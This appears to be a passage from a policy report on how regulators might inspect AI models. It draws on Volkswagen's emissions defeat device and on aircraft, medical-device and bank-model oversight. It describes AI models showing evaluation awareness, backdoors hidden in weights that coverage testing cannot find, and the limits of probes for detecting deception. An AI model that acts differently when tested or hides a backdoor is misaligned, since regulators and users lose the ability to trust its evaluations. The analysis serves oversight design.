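Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their emission controls properly during emissions tests and cut them back on the road. According to the EPA, the cars' software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the time since the engine had started and the air pressure to distinguish a test from normal driving.

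Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found Volkswagen's excess emissions without seeing any code. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that neither the equipment nor the limit was the problem.

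The road tests couldn't show why the Volkswagens did so badly. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that didn't fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues at universities in Germany and California published an analysis of the engine software. It compared the distance the car had travelled since it started with the distance it would have covered at the same point in each official test. If the two stayed close enough, the car behaved as if it were being tested. The researchers then wrote a program that searched for this logic in about 900 versions of the software, and found it in roughly 400. They also found a cruder device in a Fiat, which cut back its emission controls 26 minutes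 and 40 seconds after starting, when the standard European test of about 20 minutes would have been over.

Road tests and code analysis were both necessary, but the road tests came first and were much easier to arrange. The closest equivalent in AI is to send realistic work through ordinary accounts and compare the results with those of the official tests. An agency can do this without anyone's permission, as long as the vendor's usage policy allows it. The results are harder to interpret, however, because an agency would have to decide what counts as a comparable failure in two different conversations, while the researchers could measure nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre. Language models have also developed evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's cars could detect tests only because someone had programmed them to.

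### The four fields compared

| Field | Legal power | What the regulator usually sees | Who looks | How the law or the process protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Any inspection or test needed to determine compliance | Plans, samples of code, test evidence | FAA engineers, and designees who often work for the manufacturer | Reviews at the developer's site; criminal penalties for federal staff who leak |
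| Medical devices | Review before sale; factory inspections | Designs, risk analyses and test results; code only in special cases | FDA reviewers and inspectors | A ban on revealing trade secrets learned through inspections |
| Bank models | Examination of all the bank's affairs | The bank's own validation work; the vendor's code rarely | The bank's validators, then examiners | Confidential examination reports; privilege survives disclosure to examiners |
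| Car emissions before 2015 | Approval before sale; demands for information; tests | Laboratory results, mostly the manufacturer's own | Manufacturers, with checks by the EPA and California | Confidential treatment of business information |

Regulators in all four fields could see more than they usually examined. None relied solely on a copy of a product's software to judge whether it was safe, and AI vendors can fairly point this out when a government asks for their weights. But these precedents don't justify limiting access to an API, because the FAA can read source code and an examiner can question a bank's staff under oath.

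### Source code can be read, but weights have to be run

A programmer who reads the Volkswagen software can find the instruction that compares the distance the car has travelled with the test schedule, and can work out its purpose. A program can search for the same instruction in hundreds of other versions. A language model's weights can't be inspected this way. Reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one per second would take about 89,000 years and would not reveal whether the model had a backdoor.

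The difference also affects how regulators judge whether testing was thorough. For Level A aircraft software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program cheats when three conditions all hold:

steering wheel still AND distance fits the test AND engine running for less than 30 minutes

Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions are true and three in which a different condition is false each time. The first test makes the program run the cheating code, and a reviewer would then ask which requirement that code was supposed to meet. If no test ran that code, the coverage report would show a gap, which is also suspicious.

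This measure is useless for weights. In an ordinary "dense" language model, every layer's weights help process every token, so a single prompt would give complete coverage. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, but a modest number of varied prompts would cover the rest. Even then, a backdoor could remain hidden, because its trigger depends on the combination of numbers passing through the weights and not on a separate, unused piece of code.

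Updates cause a similar problem. Under FAA guidance, a developer that changes approved aircraft software should work out what the change affects and which checks to repeat. If the change affects only a display's colour, the developer may be able to show that it can't affect the autopilot. Nobody can reliably limit the effects of fine-tuning a model in this way, since even training on Wikipedia can break a safeguard, so an agency has to rerun its important tests after any change to the weights.

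An agency with only the right to inspect a file of weights would gain very little. The nearest counterpart to code review is the right to run procedures on the weights, such as fitting a probe or fine-tuning. The results are less conclusive than those of code review, because static analysis can sometimes prove that a program is free of a certain kind of fault, whereas a probe can't prove that a model isn't deceptive.

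Part of an AI service is ordinary software that people can read. The input and output filters are often models themselves, but code controls when they run, routes requests to other models and adds system prompts. A reviewer who read the serving code for the first version of Fable 5 could presumably have found its hidden safeguard without examining the weights. For these parts of the system, an agency could use the aircraft regulators' method almost unchanged, sampling code and tracing a requirement from the safety plan to the test.

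Legal power like the FAA's would also suit experiments on model weights quite well. It covers any test necessary to determine compliance and doesn't list techniques, so a similar law for AI wouldn't become outdated when researchers invented new probes. In certification flight tests, FAA pilots can fly aircraft that still belong to the manufacturer. An AI agency could likewise run experiments on weights that stay with the vendor, as long as the law obliged the vendor to supply computing power and technical help. The agency would also need enough specialists to choose the right experiments, and the FAA didn't have enough for MCAS.
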